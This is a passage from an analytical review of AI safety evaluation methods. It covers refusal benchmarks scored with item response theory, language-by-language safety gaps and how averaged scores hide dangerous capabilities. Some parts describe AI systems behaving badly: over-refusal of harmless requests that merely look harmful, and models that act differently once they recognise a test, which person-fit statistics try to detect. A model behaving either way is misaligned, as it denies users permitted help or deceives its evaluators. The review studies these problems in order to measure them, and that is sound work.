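*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* covers more ground, with 192 models and eight benchmarks, including tests of truthfulness and of harmless requests that merely look harmful. Its researchers estimated one ability per model on each benchmark. They then looked for common factors in the results of the 134 models that had a valid score on every item. One factor explains 47% of the variance, two explain 69% and three explain 77%. These are the three factors:

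| Factor | Benchmarks | How the responses were marked |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, Adversarial Humanities Benchmark, OR-Bench-Hard (reversed) | By language models |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, Do-Not-Answer | By a text-similarity measure and a trained classifier |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench, Health-ORSC | By matching strings of text |

This result seems to support the view that safety is several traits, but it is weaker evidence that refusal is. The refusal and truthfulness factors are unrelated (their correlation is 0.01), but few people would expect a model that refuses harmful requests to be better informed about common myths. Two of the benchmarks that consist of harmful requests, HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, correlate at 0.89, as they would if refusal were a single trait. The HarmBench version used here has only 296 items, so it presumably leaves out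 the copyright requests.

Two other sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and Do-Not-Answer, fall under other factors, which might mean that refusal has several parts. For AdvBench, the reason may instead be the marking method, because it shares its factor with the only other benchmark marked by string matching (see the last column of the table). If some models refuse in words that the matching program doesn't recognise, they will lose marks on both benchmarks, and their scores on the two will rise and fall together whatever the requests are about. Marking all eight benchmarks with the same judge would show how much of the third factor remains.

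The researchers are confident only of the first two dimensions. They also fitted the individual items directly and tested the result on models they had left out of the fit. Adding a second ability improved the log-probability of each response by about 0.022, a third by 0.010 and a fourth by 0.003. One standard criterion that penalizes extra parameters supported two abilities, while the factor analysis of benchmarks supported three.

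Scores on OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards models for answering harmless requests that look dangerous, correlate at between −0.67 and −0.77 with scores on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench. Models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones, so a developer can raise a model's HarmBench score by making it refuse more of everything.

This affects any average that includes both kinds of benchmark, because the scores partly cancel. For HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard together, 25 well-chosen items reproduced models' ranking on the plain average with a correlation of 0.79. Reversing OR-Bench-Hard, so that refusing harmless requests counted in a model's favour, raised the correlation to 0.96. The reversed average is a much cleaner measure of one trait, but that trait is strictness, and nobody wants a model that maximizes it. This is a good reason to report refusals of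 harmful and harmless requests separately.

### A study that found no trade-off

Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, appear to reach the opposite result. Across 21 open-weight models, they find a correlation of −0.032 between how often a model refuses harmless requests and how often it complies with harmful ones. If models that refuse more harmless requests also refused more harmful ones, the correlation should be clearly negative. They conclude that the two failures are effectively independent.

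One model, Airavata, strongly influences that number. This small model from India refused 40.7% of the harmless requests on OR-Bench and complied with 11.7% of the harmful ones. No other model refused more than about 11% of the harmless requests. Without Airavata, the correlation recalculated from the published figures is about −0.40, in the same direction as in the eight-benchmark study. With 20 models, a correlation of that size could still be chance, and dropping a model after seeing its results is not rigorous.

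Unreliable scoring probably weakened the correlation too. Al Hasan and Biswas had two language models judge every response. The judges' estimates of how often each model refused harmless requests correlated at 0.990, but their estimates of harmful compliance correlated at only 0.356, and noise this large would hide much of a real relationship. One judge put Llama 3.1 8B's rate of harmful compliance on a set of toxic prompts at 0.11% and the other at 1.12%. The judges mostly disagreed about responses that mixed help with disclaimers.

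Strictness alone can't describe Airavata, or Qwen 2.5 7B, which refused 0.8% of the harmless requests and complied with 0.16% of the harmful ones. A model's refusals depend both on where it draws the line and on how well it can tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Moving the line reduces one kind of error but increases the other, while getting better at telling requests apart reduces both. The eight-benchmark study suggests that where models draw the line may account for most of the variation across a large group, but it isn't the only thing that matters about any one model.

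### Models with an unlikely pattern of answers

If one ability explains the responses to a benchmark, it also predicts which items a model should fail. A model that passes only one of two items probably passed the easier one. Under the one-parameter formula, the odds of this are about 55 to 1 if the items' difficulties are 4 units apart. So a model that repeatedly fails easy items and passes hard ones is unusual, even if its total score is ordinary.

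Psychometricians measure this with person-fit statistics, which compare a test-taker's whole set of answers with what the formula predicts at that level of ability. In exams for people, a poor fit can indicate cheating or carelessness. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* uses the same idea to look for models that behave differently on part of a safety test, for example because something in that part reveals that it is a test. The method is much less sensitive to a model that becomes more cautious on every item, since that model looks like an ordinary one with higher ability.

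The interpretation of person-fit statistics depends on whether refusal is one trait. Suppose it is two, and a model is strict about weapons but lax about fraud. The model will fail some fraud items that most models pass, and pass some weapons items that most models fail. A formula that assumes a single ability will count this pattern as suspicious, though the model is merely uneven. The researchers limited the problem by using only HarmBench's standard requests. Even so, a poor fit is a reason to look at the responses, and isn't evidence of deception by itself.

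### Why the studies disagree

The studies disagree partly because they used different requests. MultiJail covers 18 types of harm, including theft, weapons and self-harm, but not copyright. A quarter of HarmBench's items are copyright requests, and removing them makes the advantage of assuming several abilities rather than one much smaller. The eight-benchmark study also includes truthfulness and harmless requests, so it would have found more than one dimension even if refusal of harmful requests were perfectly uniform.

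The models differ as well. Zhang and colleagues tested 61 configurations of only 16 base models, running most of them at four settings for output randomness. Every OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek configuration gave unsafe responses to between 2.3% and 6.6% of prompts, while some Grok configurations reached 28.1%. A few very lenient models that fail more often on nearly every type of harm will create high correlations between the types, just as pooling weak and strong models does for history and chemistry. Repeating the analysis without Grok would show how much of the single dimension comes from the difference between Grok and the other models. The HarmBench models vary even more in strictness, which should also have favoured a single dimension, so the evidence there for several abilities is harder to dismiss.

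Scoring could matter too, but nobody has measured its effect. Zhang and colleagues used one judge and counted a response as safe if it scored 4 or 5 out of 5, which includes partial refusals that give only general information. Stewart and colleagues required a perfect score from two judges, so a cautious but partly helpful reply passes in the first study and fails in the second. If such replies are more common for long scenarios than for direct requests, the strict pass mark alone could separate the two types. The researchers acknowledge that a different pass mark, or HarmBench's original scoring method, might change the number of dimensions.

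The criterion for calling a test one-dimensional probably matters most. Zhang and colleagues follow a common rule of thumb and treat a test as one-dimensional if its first eigenvalue is more than three times its second. Eigenvalues measure how much of the variation each successive dimension accounts for. The ratio was 7.37 on MultiJail. On XSafety, a second multilingual benchmark, it was 3.31, which they call borderline.

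This rule is very permissive. If a test has two equally large groups of items, each measuring its own ability without error, and the abilities correlate at r, the ratio is

(1 + r) / (1 − r)

A correlation of 0.5 gives a ratio of 3, so the rule would accept two abilities that share only a quarter of their variance. The correlation between standard and contextual requests on HarmBench, r = 0.785, gives a ratio of 8.3, higher than MultiJail's. Even the three abilities that Stewart and colleagues estimated, including copyright, would pass, with a ratio of about 4.4 given their correlations and the number of items of each type. Random error would lower these figures somewhat. But the two studies could be describing much the same pattern, one as a single dimension and the other as several.

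Other results in the MultiJail study fit this interpretation. After allowing for a single ability, responses to prompts about the same type of harm are still slightly more alike than responses to prompts about different types. The average leftover correlations are 0.027 and 0.004, a tiny difference but one far too consistent to be chance. The models also agree only moderately on which types of harm are hardest to handle safely (Kendall's W is 0.465, where 1 would be perfect agreement). Zhang and colleagues cite this as a sign that models aren't simply refusing everything. It also counts somewhat against the claim of one dimension, because a single ability should put the types in roughly the same order for every model. Unsafe responses are rare, though, so chance could account for some of the differences in order.

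Zhang and colleagues also cite research that found a single internal direction controls refusal in language models. But *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) found that different kinds of refusal have distinct internal directions, although strengthening any of them has nearly the same effect on how often a model refuses. Neither finding settles how models compare with one another, because even if every model had a single mechanism for refusing, the models could still differ in which requests trigger it.

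The high agreement between ability estimates and raw scores doesn't settle whether refusal is one trait either. Spagliardi and colleagues found rank correlations of at least 0.97 between the two on all six of their safety benchmarks, including HarmBench, and took this as support for the one-ability formula. But the ability estimate is close to a weighted total of the same responses, so it would rank models much as the raw score does even if the benchmark measured three unrelated things.

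### The analysis that would decide it

Both datasets are public, so a first step would be to calculate the eigenvalue ratio for HarmBench and run the hidden-response comparison on MultiJail, starting with its English prompts. Neither requires new responses. If modeling several abilities instead of one improves predictions on MultiJail by about 0.015 per response, as it did on HarmBench without the copyright requests, the studies' conclusions differ mainly because they define "one dimension" differently. If the gain is closer to the 0.00035 found on MMLU, refusals in MultiJail are more uniform than those in HarmBench, and the difference must come from the requests, the models or the scoring.

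To separate those three, researchers would have to give the same models both sets of requests and score all the responses in the same way, using more than one pass mark. They should hide whole model families instead of scattered responses, so that the hidden responses can't be inferred from those of closely related models. They should also allow flexible curves in the one-ability formula and check that each formula has reached its best fit. It would be most useful to report the correlations between the abilities, with their uncertainty. A correlation of 0.97 between refusing fraud and refusing weapons requests would justify a single refusal score for most purposes, but one of 0.7 would not, even if a significance test rejected a single trait in both cases.

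## Whether safety behaviour is the same in every language

A model that reliably refuses harmful requests in English may be less reliable in Swahili. Several studies from 2023 and 2024 found this pattern. Zhang and colleagues cite three in which models gave more unsafe answers in low-resource languages, such as Swahili, Bengali and Javanese, which have little text for models to learn from. In 2024, Shen and colleagues suggested a cause when they found that safety training often helped more in high-resource languages.

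Comparing languages requires the same requests in each language, and the available datasets all involve some compromise. MultiJail has 315 English prompts, each with nine translations. XSafety has about 28,000 prompts in ten languages, but it relies on Google Translate for translation. M-ALERT has 75,000 prompts but covers only five high-resource European languages. LinguaSafe, from 2025, covers 12 languages and includes some prompts written from scratch by native speakers. Those probably sound more natural, but they have no counterparts in the other languages, so a tester can't compare results item by item.

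### How the Stanford study works

In May 2026, Zhang and colleagues at Stanford University tried to explain why safety differs between languages. They ran every MultiJail prompt ten times in every language on each of 61 configurations of 16 models, which produced about 1.9 million responses. GPT-5.2 judged whether each response was safe. An eigenvalue ratio of 7.37 had led them to treat refusal as one trait, so they fitted one formula to all 18 types of harm.

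The formula combines a model's general robustness (θ), its gain or loss in robustness in a particular language (δ), the prompt's difficulty in English (β), the language's overall difficulty (γ), and any extra difficulty of that prompt in that language (τ).

To separate γ from τ, the researchers kept τ close to zero, but not fixed at zero, for the 40 anchor prompts chosen by Lord's chi-square. They had also tried iterative purification without first removing prompts that almost all or almost no configurations handled safely. In that version, γ and τ correlated at 0.943, so the fit could hardly distinguish a harder language from a set of harder prompts.

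Their simulations showed that this choice of anchors can fail when many prompts become harder and none easier. The simulations also gave each of the 61 configurations an independent ability, but the real configurations come from only 16 models, so the real anchors may be less reliable than the simulated ones.

For the other prompts, the researchers used a horseshoe prior, which pulls small gaps almost to zero and leaves large ones nearly unchanged, whereas a normal prior shrinks all equally uncertain gaps by the same proportion. A horseshoe prior suits a dataset in which most prompts behave the same way in every language. MultiJail may not be like that, because even with this prior the median size of τ is 0.46. On a prompt of average discrimination (2.72), a gap of that size changes the log-odds by 2.72 × 0.46, or 1.25, enough to lower a 95% chance of a safe response to about 84%.

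### Models that were least safe in English

English was the least safe of the ten languages for 22 of the 61 configurations, contrary to what the earlier studies would predict. English also had the highest rate of unsafe responses overall. The 22 configurations come from three developers:

| Developer | Base models | Configurations | Least safe in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 6 | 24 | 0 |
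| xAI (Grok) | 4 | 16 | 16 |
| OpenAI | 3 | 12 | 0 |
| Anthropic | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| DeepSeek | 1 | 4 | 4 |

The 61 configurations are far from independent. Different settings of one model have almost the same δ values, with a correlation of 0.977. By the formula for related models, the 61 configurations provide about as much information as 16 independent ones. When Zhang and colleagues used each base model only once, English was least safe for six of the 16, presumably the four Grok models, DeepSeek's and one of Anthropic's. That is nearly the same proportion as 22 of 61, but it is much weaker evidence than 22 independent cases would be. If all ten languages were equally safe and each developer's models shared one randomly chosen worst language, English would be worst for at least two of five developers about 8% of the time.

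Grok's gap between English and Bengali is too large to be chance. Its configurations gave unsafe responses to 22.0% of English prompts and 12.3% of Bengali ones, or 35.4% and 18.8% without step-by-step reasoning. Grok also accounts for much of the overall pattern, because it makes up 16 of the 61 configurations and its gap alone adds about 2.5 points to the overall difference between the two languages. DeepSeek's responses were unsafe only about 3% of the time, so its differences between languages are probably small.

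The researchers repeated the test on XSafety, which shares four of MultiJail's languages, and English was again the least safe language for 22 configurations, this time out of 53. They regard this as confirmation, but the 22 configurations weren't the same ones. On XSafety, eight fewer Grok configurations showed the pattern, while eight OpenAI configurations did, up from none on MultiJail. Both datasets contradict the rule that low-resource languages are always the least safe, but they differ on which developers' models are exceptions. Most of the models tested are smaller, cheaper versions, such as GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the results may not hold for the developers' strongest models.

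OpenAI's models still often had their highest rates of unsafe responses on MultiJail in Swahili or Javanese. In low-resource languages, a model was also more likely to give both safe and unsafe responses to the same prompt, so a single run can easily miss unsafe behaviour. If a model responds unsafely to a prompt one time in ten, one run will miss the problem 90% of the time, while ten runs will miss it about 35% of the time.

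### A harder language or weaker models

The count of 22 comes from raw failure rates, so it doesn't depend on the formula or its reference language. When Zhang and colleagues refitted the formula with each of the nine other languages as the reference, English was still the least safe language for 19 to 22 configurations. The formula's explanation of why languages differ is much less certain.

With English as the reference, the average δ in the other nine languages is −0.26, so models seem less robust outside English. But the way the researchers count prompts that are harder than in English implies that γ is negative in all nine, so those languages seem easier. Adding 0.26 to δ and γ for each of the nine languages would fit the responses equally well, and models would then be, on average, as robust in those languages as in English.

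The researchers describe Claude and GPT models as strongly centred on English because their δ values are mostly negative, but the size and even the sign of those values depend on where the analyst sets zero. Wherever zero is set, Claude and GPT models are still relatively less safe outside English than in it when compared with Grok models.

The same problem affects the counts of harder prompts. The researchers estimate that 44% of the non-anchor prompts are harder in Javanese than in English, compared with 34% in Swahili and 17% to 27% in the other languages. If γ were 0.26 higher, all these percentages would rise.

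The horseshoe prior doesn't solve this. The researchers point out that γ and the average τ correlate at only 0.081 under the horseshoe prior, compared with −0.191 under a normal one. But each correlation covers just nine languages, so neither is distinguishable from zero. And a low correlation would show only that the prior kept the two terms apart, not that it divided the difficulty between them correctly.

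### Refusal and incomprehension

A model might seem safer in Javanese because it doesn't understand the request. Zhang and colleagues checked this for Grok by having GPT-4.1 mini look for responses in which the model had failed to understand the language. These are the results for four languages, with 50,400 responses in each:

| Language | Responses flagged as not understood | Unsafe responses | Unsafe after correction |
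|---|---|---|---|
| English | 288 | 22.0% | 22.3% |
| Javanese | 2,040 | 15.4% | 16.1% |
| Swahili | 907 | 14.7% | 15.0% |
| Bengali | 330 | 12.3% | 12.5% |

Removing flagged responses and those the developer's software blocked barely changes the rates. For Javanese to be as unsafe as English, about 13,000 more responses would have to be misunderstandings, over six times as many as the check found. So outright failure to understand can't explain Grok's results.

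Partial understanding is harder to rule out. The judge, GPT-4.1 mini, was instructed to count any refusal of a harmful request as genuine, so a model that recognised one alarming word and refused without understanding the rest would pass. A model's Javanese might also be too weak for it to give useful instructions, and the judge counts vague answers as safe. The researchers partly addressed this second concern by reading 300 prompt-response pairs from the configurations that were least safe in English. The English responses typically gave detailed help, while those in low-resource languages were short refusals.

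Harmless requests would be a better test. If Grok also refuses more of these in Javanese, it is probably just more cautious in a language it handles less well. MultiJail has no matching set of harmless requests, but GPT-5.2 rated 45 of MultiJail's 315 English prompts as harmless or mostly harmless, including one about how to keep criminals from using a stolen credit card number. Starting with those 45 prompts would take little work.

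### How much translation explains

Zhang and colleagues compared τ with four automatic measures of translation quality. Better translations had slightly smaller gaps, with a correlation of about −0.10, so translation quality explains about 1% of the variation in τ. Native speakers also rated 945 translations into Chinese, Thai and Bengali, and their ratings had almost no correlation with τ (−0.010). By contrast, correcting the questions and the marking in MGSM, an arithmetic benchmark, removed most of GPT-5's gap between French and English.

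Fixing bad translations could matter a lot for individual prompts, even though the figure is only 1%. The native speakers rated only 40 of the 945 as poor or unintelligible, and those prompts had an average τ of 0.58, compared with 0.13 for good translations. If τ has a standard deviation of about 1, a difference of that size in 4% of the prompts would account for just under 1% of the variation. Fixing the translations would therefore change little overall.

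One English prompt asks how to hot-wire a car without setting off the alarm, but the Bengali version asks how to warm the car up. Only 43% of the Bengali responses counted as safe, although explaining how to warm up a car is presumably harmless. This prompt accounts for seven of the 15 largest values of τ, each in a different language. The six severe mistranslations that the researchers list are all in Bengali or Chinese, yet the prompt's τ is almost as large in Thai as in Bengali. The English version may be the unusual one, because "hot-wire" clearly implies theft and other languages may have no equally clear word.

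The researchers also found that large gaps are more common for concrete harms such as theft and weapons than for abstract ones such as discrimination. Among the 100 largest gaps, the 18 that involve theft average a τ of 4.02. Without the seven largest gaps from the hot-wiring prompt, that average falls to about 2.1, slightly below the average for discrimination. Theft stayed near the top with other reference languages, but the hot-wiring prompt could explain that too, since its τ differs greatly between languages (for example, 2.4 in Chinese and 8.6 in Swahili). Weapons prompts are better evidence for the pattern, with an average of 2.70 across 16 gaps.

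Cultural differences may explain some of the rest. Native speakers reviewed 30 perfectly translated prompts with very large gaps and found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12, such as a reference to the FBI or US Social Security numbers. They didn't review prompts with small gaps, so it is unclear whether 12 out of 30 is unusual. Zhang and colleagues treat culture only as a plausible contributor.

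### Predicting results in a new language

The formula can also predict results in a language it wasn't fitted on. Zhang and colleagues left out one language at a time and measured the predictions for it by AUC, the chance that a random safe response had a higher predicted probability of being safe than a random unsafe one. The average AUC was 0.875, with a range of 0.765 to 0.910 across languages, compared with 0.5 for random guessing.

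Models and prompts therefore keep much of their order across languages. But this result doesn't show that a new language is as safe as the others. AUC depends only on how the predictions are ordered, so it would hardly change if every response in the new language were less safe by the same amount. The result also doesn't support the estimates of τ, because the formula has no information about τ for a language that wasn't in the data used to fit it, and the AUC was 0.875 with or without that term.

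The simpler methods in the comparison also had a handicap. Those that relied on earlier results in the same language had none to use, so they scored 0.5. The best of the others used each model's average safety rate and scored 0.701. The comparison left out the obvious alternative of combining a model's average with the results for the same prompt in the other nine languages.

Other tests give better evidence for τ. When the researchers hid a random fifth of the responses, including τ raised the AUC from 0.887 to 0.939. When they hid all of one developer's models, τ raised it from 0.807 to 0.834, so gaps estimated from four developers' models help predict a fifth developer's. However, a simple table of average safety rates for each prompt in each language reached 0.863 on this second test. The formula is therefore more useful for investigating why prompts behave differently than for predicting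 how a new developer's models will behave.

### Tests by governments and developers

Government AI institutes report results for each language separately. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, describe a test that Singapore led with institutes and offices from seven other countries and the European Union. The test covered two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, with up to 699 prompts in each of ten languages. People made the final judgment on whether each response was acceptable.

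English did slightly better than most other languages, and every language was within about 10 to 15 percentage points of it. But the pattern depended on the type of harm. On privacy, English scored below the best language by about 8 points for one model and 14 for the other. On attempts to override a model's safety instructions, at least one model gave acceptable responses only about half the time in Japanese, Korean and Swahili. Japanese and Korean have plenty of training text, so a lack of it can't be the whole explanation. The two models also differed by up to 31 points in Swahili, and averaging their scores would hide that difference.

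Vij and colleagues acknowledge that their results are indicative. The results come from a single run per language, and most languages had few annotators. Each institute judged its own languages, so stricter annotators could make a language look less safe. This problem is limited but not removed by Vij and colleagues' finding that over 80% of the mismatches with English came from real differences in the responses. Laws also differ, and Canada's institute, which judged the Cantonese responses by Canadian law, found that some prompts no longer described a misuse. Incomprehension was also easier to find than in the Grok check, as responses in Farsi, Telugu and Swahili contained more meaningless or invented content.

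The test also gives a reason to distrust automated comparisons between languages. The AI judge disagreed with people on 18.9% of responses in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin. These rates are as large as the gaps the test was meant to measure. They disagreed most often when the judge accepted a response that opened with a warning and then gave harmful information. GPT-5.2, the judge in the Stanford study, did better, agreeing with two human evaluators on 93% and 97% of responses. But that check covered only 30 responses per language, and the researchers relied on Google Translate for most of the languages. When they used Claude 4.5 Sonnet as the judge instead, the unsafe rate of one GPT-4o mini configuration rose from 6.6% to 9.7%.

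Developers test several languages but tend to publish one number. Anthropic's September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 covers harmful requests in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian. Without a system prompt, the model gave harmless responses 94.67% of the time across all seven. If each language has the same number of prompts, the rate could be 94.67% in every language, or 96% in six and less than 87% in the seventh. Anthropic's June card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 also reported a pooled rate for these languages. In February, Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6 on a harder set of harmless requests in English only.

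For an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, *Section 8*, an outside summary of the system card, reports "minimal differences" across the seven languages. That is somewhat reassuring, but it isn't a number, and the seven don't include Swahili, Bengali or Javanese. Anthropic's *Multilingual support* lists capability scores by language, which for the lowest-scoring model range from over 97% in German to 94.0% in Swahili and 87.0% in Yoruba. Anthropic's researchers have also found that Claude expressed different values when giving feedback on the same business plan in Hindi and in Russian, according to The Week's *Why AI behaves differently in different languages*. Anthropic could therefore publish a table of safety scores like the one for capability, and for the seven languages it would need no new tests.

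The main safety and jailbreak evaluations in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) give results by type of harm, not by language. Yet the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose founders include Anthropic and OpenAI, recommends breaking results down by language, type of harm and disagreement among raters instead of giving a single aggregate score, in its brief *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026). (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) The brief also recommends testing the model separately from the finished product, because a failure outside English could come from the model, the filters around it, or both.

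## What averages do to dangerous-capability evaluations

Before releasing a model, developers run dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether the model could cause a particular serious harm, such as a large cyberattack, or help someone else cause it. An average over the test items shows how much the model can do overall, but causing a given harm takes a specific set of abilities. The right summary of the scores therefore depends on how those abilities combine.

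### Mean, maximum and chain

Suppose a test covers five domains, and a developer has promised stronger safeguards for any model that averages at least 60%. A model scores 90% in one domain, 30% in two and 25% in the other two. Its average is 40%, well below the threshold. But if competence in any one domain is enough to cause serious harm, the figure that matters is the maximum, 90%. Someone who could try all five would do better still. If the scores are chances of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one works is

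1 − (0.1 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.75 × 0.75) = 97%

Suppose the harm requires five steps, and a model scores 90% on four of them and 10% on the fifth. Its average is 74%, above the threshold. If the steps are independent, the chance of completing all five is 0.9⁴ × 0.1, or about 7%.

Moving the threshold can't fix both errors. Any threshold low enough to catch the first model, which averages 40%, would also catch the second, which averages 74% but would nearly always fail.

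There are usually several routes to a real harm, each with several steps. An analyst would multiply the chances of success at each step of a route, then look at the route with the highest result. This calculation leaves out any route that nobody thought of. It also requires scores that are close to the chances of success, and a model that correctly answers 90% of multiple-choice questions about a step may succeed at carrying it out much less often.

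### When the steps are not independent

Multiplying the scores is correct only if success at one step doesn't change the chance of success at the next. In the example, this assumption matters little, because the chance of completing every step can't exceed the chance of completing the weakest one, which is 10%.

The independence assumption matters much more when no step is much harder than the others. With five steps at 80% each, the chance of completing them all is 33% if the steps are independent, but 80% if success at one step always goes with success at the others. That could happen if some targets are easy at every step and others are hard at every step. Separate scores for each step can't show which figure is closer.

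Testing each step separately can also miss errors that build up. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), a paper on human judgment in autonomous AI systems, describes experiments in which earlier errors raised the error rate at later steps for models that don't reason before answering. Qwen3 with reasoning switched on stayed relatively stable up to the hundredth turn. A tester who starts each step from a clean state would overestimate how well a non-reasoning model copes with a long task.

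Retries can compensate for a weak step. If a model has a 10% chance at the fifth step and ten independent attempts, it succeeds at least once 65% of the time, and the chance of completing the whole chain rises from 7% to 43%. But repeated attempts at the same task are far from independent. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page by the AI evaluation organization METR, reports results for a GPT-5 agent on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. The agent always succeeded on about a third of these tasks, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. With this pattern, ten attempts would solve only about two thirds of the tasks, whereas they would solve nearly all of them if every attempt had an independent 50% chance.

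Retrying also requires someone to notice the failure. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that users who knew how to challenge the model's recommendations tended to catch its mistakes, while others carried them forward. The chance of completing a chain therefore depends partly on the user.

Help from a person or another tool has a larger effect, because it can replace the weak step. If someone else does the fifth step, the model's chance of completing the other four is 66%. Anthropic ran an exercise in which teams of biologists, each working with an expert in language models, planned how to protect a crop from an engineered disease. Two of the five teams included specialists in plant disease. Graders couldn't reliably tell which submissions came from those teams, and the best team without a specialist beat one of the specialist teams on every measure.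 Five teams are too few to measure the size of the effect, but the result suggests that a model can supply much of the expertise a team lacks.

### Testing the steps of a chain

Designing a test around the steps of a pathway to harm is one way to avoid guessing how abilities combine. In *ABC-Bench*, a set of biology tasks for AI agents, Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026) argue that a benchmark's tasks should match these steps so that the results together can help estimate a model's chance of completing the whole pathway.

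Their benchmark only partly achieves this. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that its two design tasks and one laboratory-automation task don't cover every step. One of the design tasks also includes the kind of work that the other tests, so multiplying all three scores would count some of that work twice. The scores are still more useful separately than averaged, because an average would hide the step where the models are most likely to fail. Three models had perfect scores on one of the two tasks with well-documented methods, but the models as a group did worst on the task with no published method.

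A small laboratory study by the same team shows how quickly feedback can fix a weak step. A model wrote scripts for a robot to assemble DNA from a commercial kit, a routine and harmless task. When a script failed to compile, a human assistant gave the model the exact error message, and the model consistently corrected the error on the next try. All three experiments succeeded, a higher success rate than in the simulated version of the task, where the model didn't always check its own work.

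Physical work may be a harder step. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reviews the evidence and finds that AI helps mainly with digital tasks. It cites a trial with 153 participants in which access to models from mid-2025 didn't significantly improve novices' ability to complete laboratory tasks. In research on computer-based tasks, by contrast, novices with AI help were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. The review also cites an analysis arguing that the need for hands-on skill is a smaller barrier than others claim.

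If the physical step is the weak one, the risk a model poses depends on who uses it. Suppose the fifth step in the example is laboratory work, at which a novice succeeds 10% of the time and a trained technician 90%. With the same model, the chance of completing the chain is 7% for the novice and 59% for the technician. Chan and colleagues therefore recommend measuring planning, troubleshooting, physical execution and recovery from failure separately, and reporting the results for each group of users.

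### Time horizons in different domains

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced METR's 50% time horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes half the time. The horizon is an average over a narrow set of work, so it is not a general measure of autonomy. According to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), the current test has 228 tasks in 79 families, all broadly relevant to software engineering.

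METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applies the idea to nine existing benchmarks. The method is a form of item response theory in which an item's difficulty is the logarithm of the time a person takes to complete it. The best models had horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more in programming, mathematics contests and science questions. Their horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks that involve operating a computer through its graphical interface, but were growing at a similar rate. The horizon of Tesla's self-driving system doubled about every 20 months, compared with every two to six months for models on the software and reasoning tests.

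These figures are rough. For some benchmarks, METR had only overall scores and had to assume how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The figures also date from the first half of 2025, and models have improved greatly since then. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) repeats METR's ratio of 40 to 100 without measuring it again. Inaccurate mouse clicks may explain part of the gap, since 75% of the failures examined on one computer-use benchmark were traced to them. A better tool could fix such errors without any improvement in reasoning.

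A gap of roughly this size can determine whether a model completes a mixed task. Suppose its horizon is 100 minutes for programming and 2 minutes for work on screen, and failure is equally likely in every minute of each kind of work. The chance of completing t minutes of work with a horizon of h is then 2^(−t/h). For a task with 60 minutes of programming and 10 minutes of screen work, this gives 66% × 3%, or about 2%. An evaluator who used the programming horizon for all 70 minutes would predict 62%. The 2% figure is reassuring only if there is no way to do the screen work with code.

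METR fits a different curve, but notes that where longer tasks are harder, the probability of success may well be the product of the probabilities for each step, with longer tasks having more steps. If the failure rate is constant, the 80% horizon should be 0.32 times the 50% horizon. *The Ineliminable Anchor* quotes a 50% horizon of about 55 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 20 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is reasonably close to the 18 minutes a constant rate predicts for the 80% horizon. A single model is weak evidence, however, and this pattern doesn't hold for every kind of task. METR found that video length had little effect on success in answering questions about videos, probably because a longer video doesn't add more steps to the question.

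The gap between the 50% and 80% horizons also matters for how an evaluator describes a risk. A 50% success rate is often enough for an attacker who can fail without consequences, but the shorter 80% horizon is more relevant when failure would expose the attacker.

### How developers summarised their results in 2026

Four documents from 2026 show a range of practice. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* covers an open-weight coding model, and Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* covers that company's first open-weight model. The other two are Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos 5.1 and OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, an announcement from shortly before OpenAI released its model Astra.

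| Document | Subgroup results | Scores compared with a preset mark | Basis of the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, Code World Model | By risk area and test, and in one case by difficulty | No | Comparison with three other open-weight models |
| Reflection AI, Beam | By risk area and test, and by difficulty for hacking | No, but several tests have a human reference score | Judgment of how much the model adds to existing risk |
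| Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5.1 | By test, and in one case by criterion | Yes, on three automated evaluations | Those results and expert judgment |
| OpenAI, Astra | By test | No mark given | Two written conditions, assessed from benchmarks and by experts |

All four avoid the mistake in the first example, because none of them averages its scores across domains and compares the result with a threshold. They do average at a lower level, over attempts, difficulty levels and people.

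A model's rank can depend on how repeated attempts are scored. On one of the ABC-Bench design tasks, Beam's average score was 27.9%, eleventh among 13 models. When Reflection AI took the best of three attempts at each target, Beam scored 51.6% and came fifth. On the other design task, Beam passed 82.1% of single attempts, again ranking eleventh, but it solved all ten targets at least once in three tries, as did ten other models. The best attempt matters to a user who can recognise it and the average matters to one who can't, so Reflection AI is right to report both.

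Meta scores hacking tasks by the best of ten attempts, because real attackers can try repeatedly, but it uses averages for chemistry and biology. The choice of ten affects the hacking score, since allowing more attempts could raise it but not lower it.

Averages can also hide differences between difficulty levels. Beam's hacking test had 14 easy challenges, 21 medium, 14 hard and one at expert level. The two best models solved 31 of the 50, or 62%. Only one model solved the expert challenge, which adds just two percentage points to the total. Forty of the challenges tested single skills, and only ten tested long, multi-stage operations. Reflection AI calls the breakdown by difficulty more informative than the total, and concludes that models handle routine challenges reliably but that their success collapses on realistic multi-step ones.

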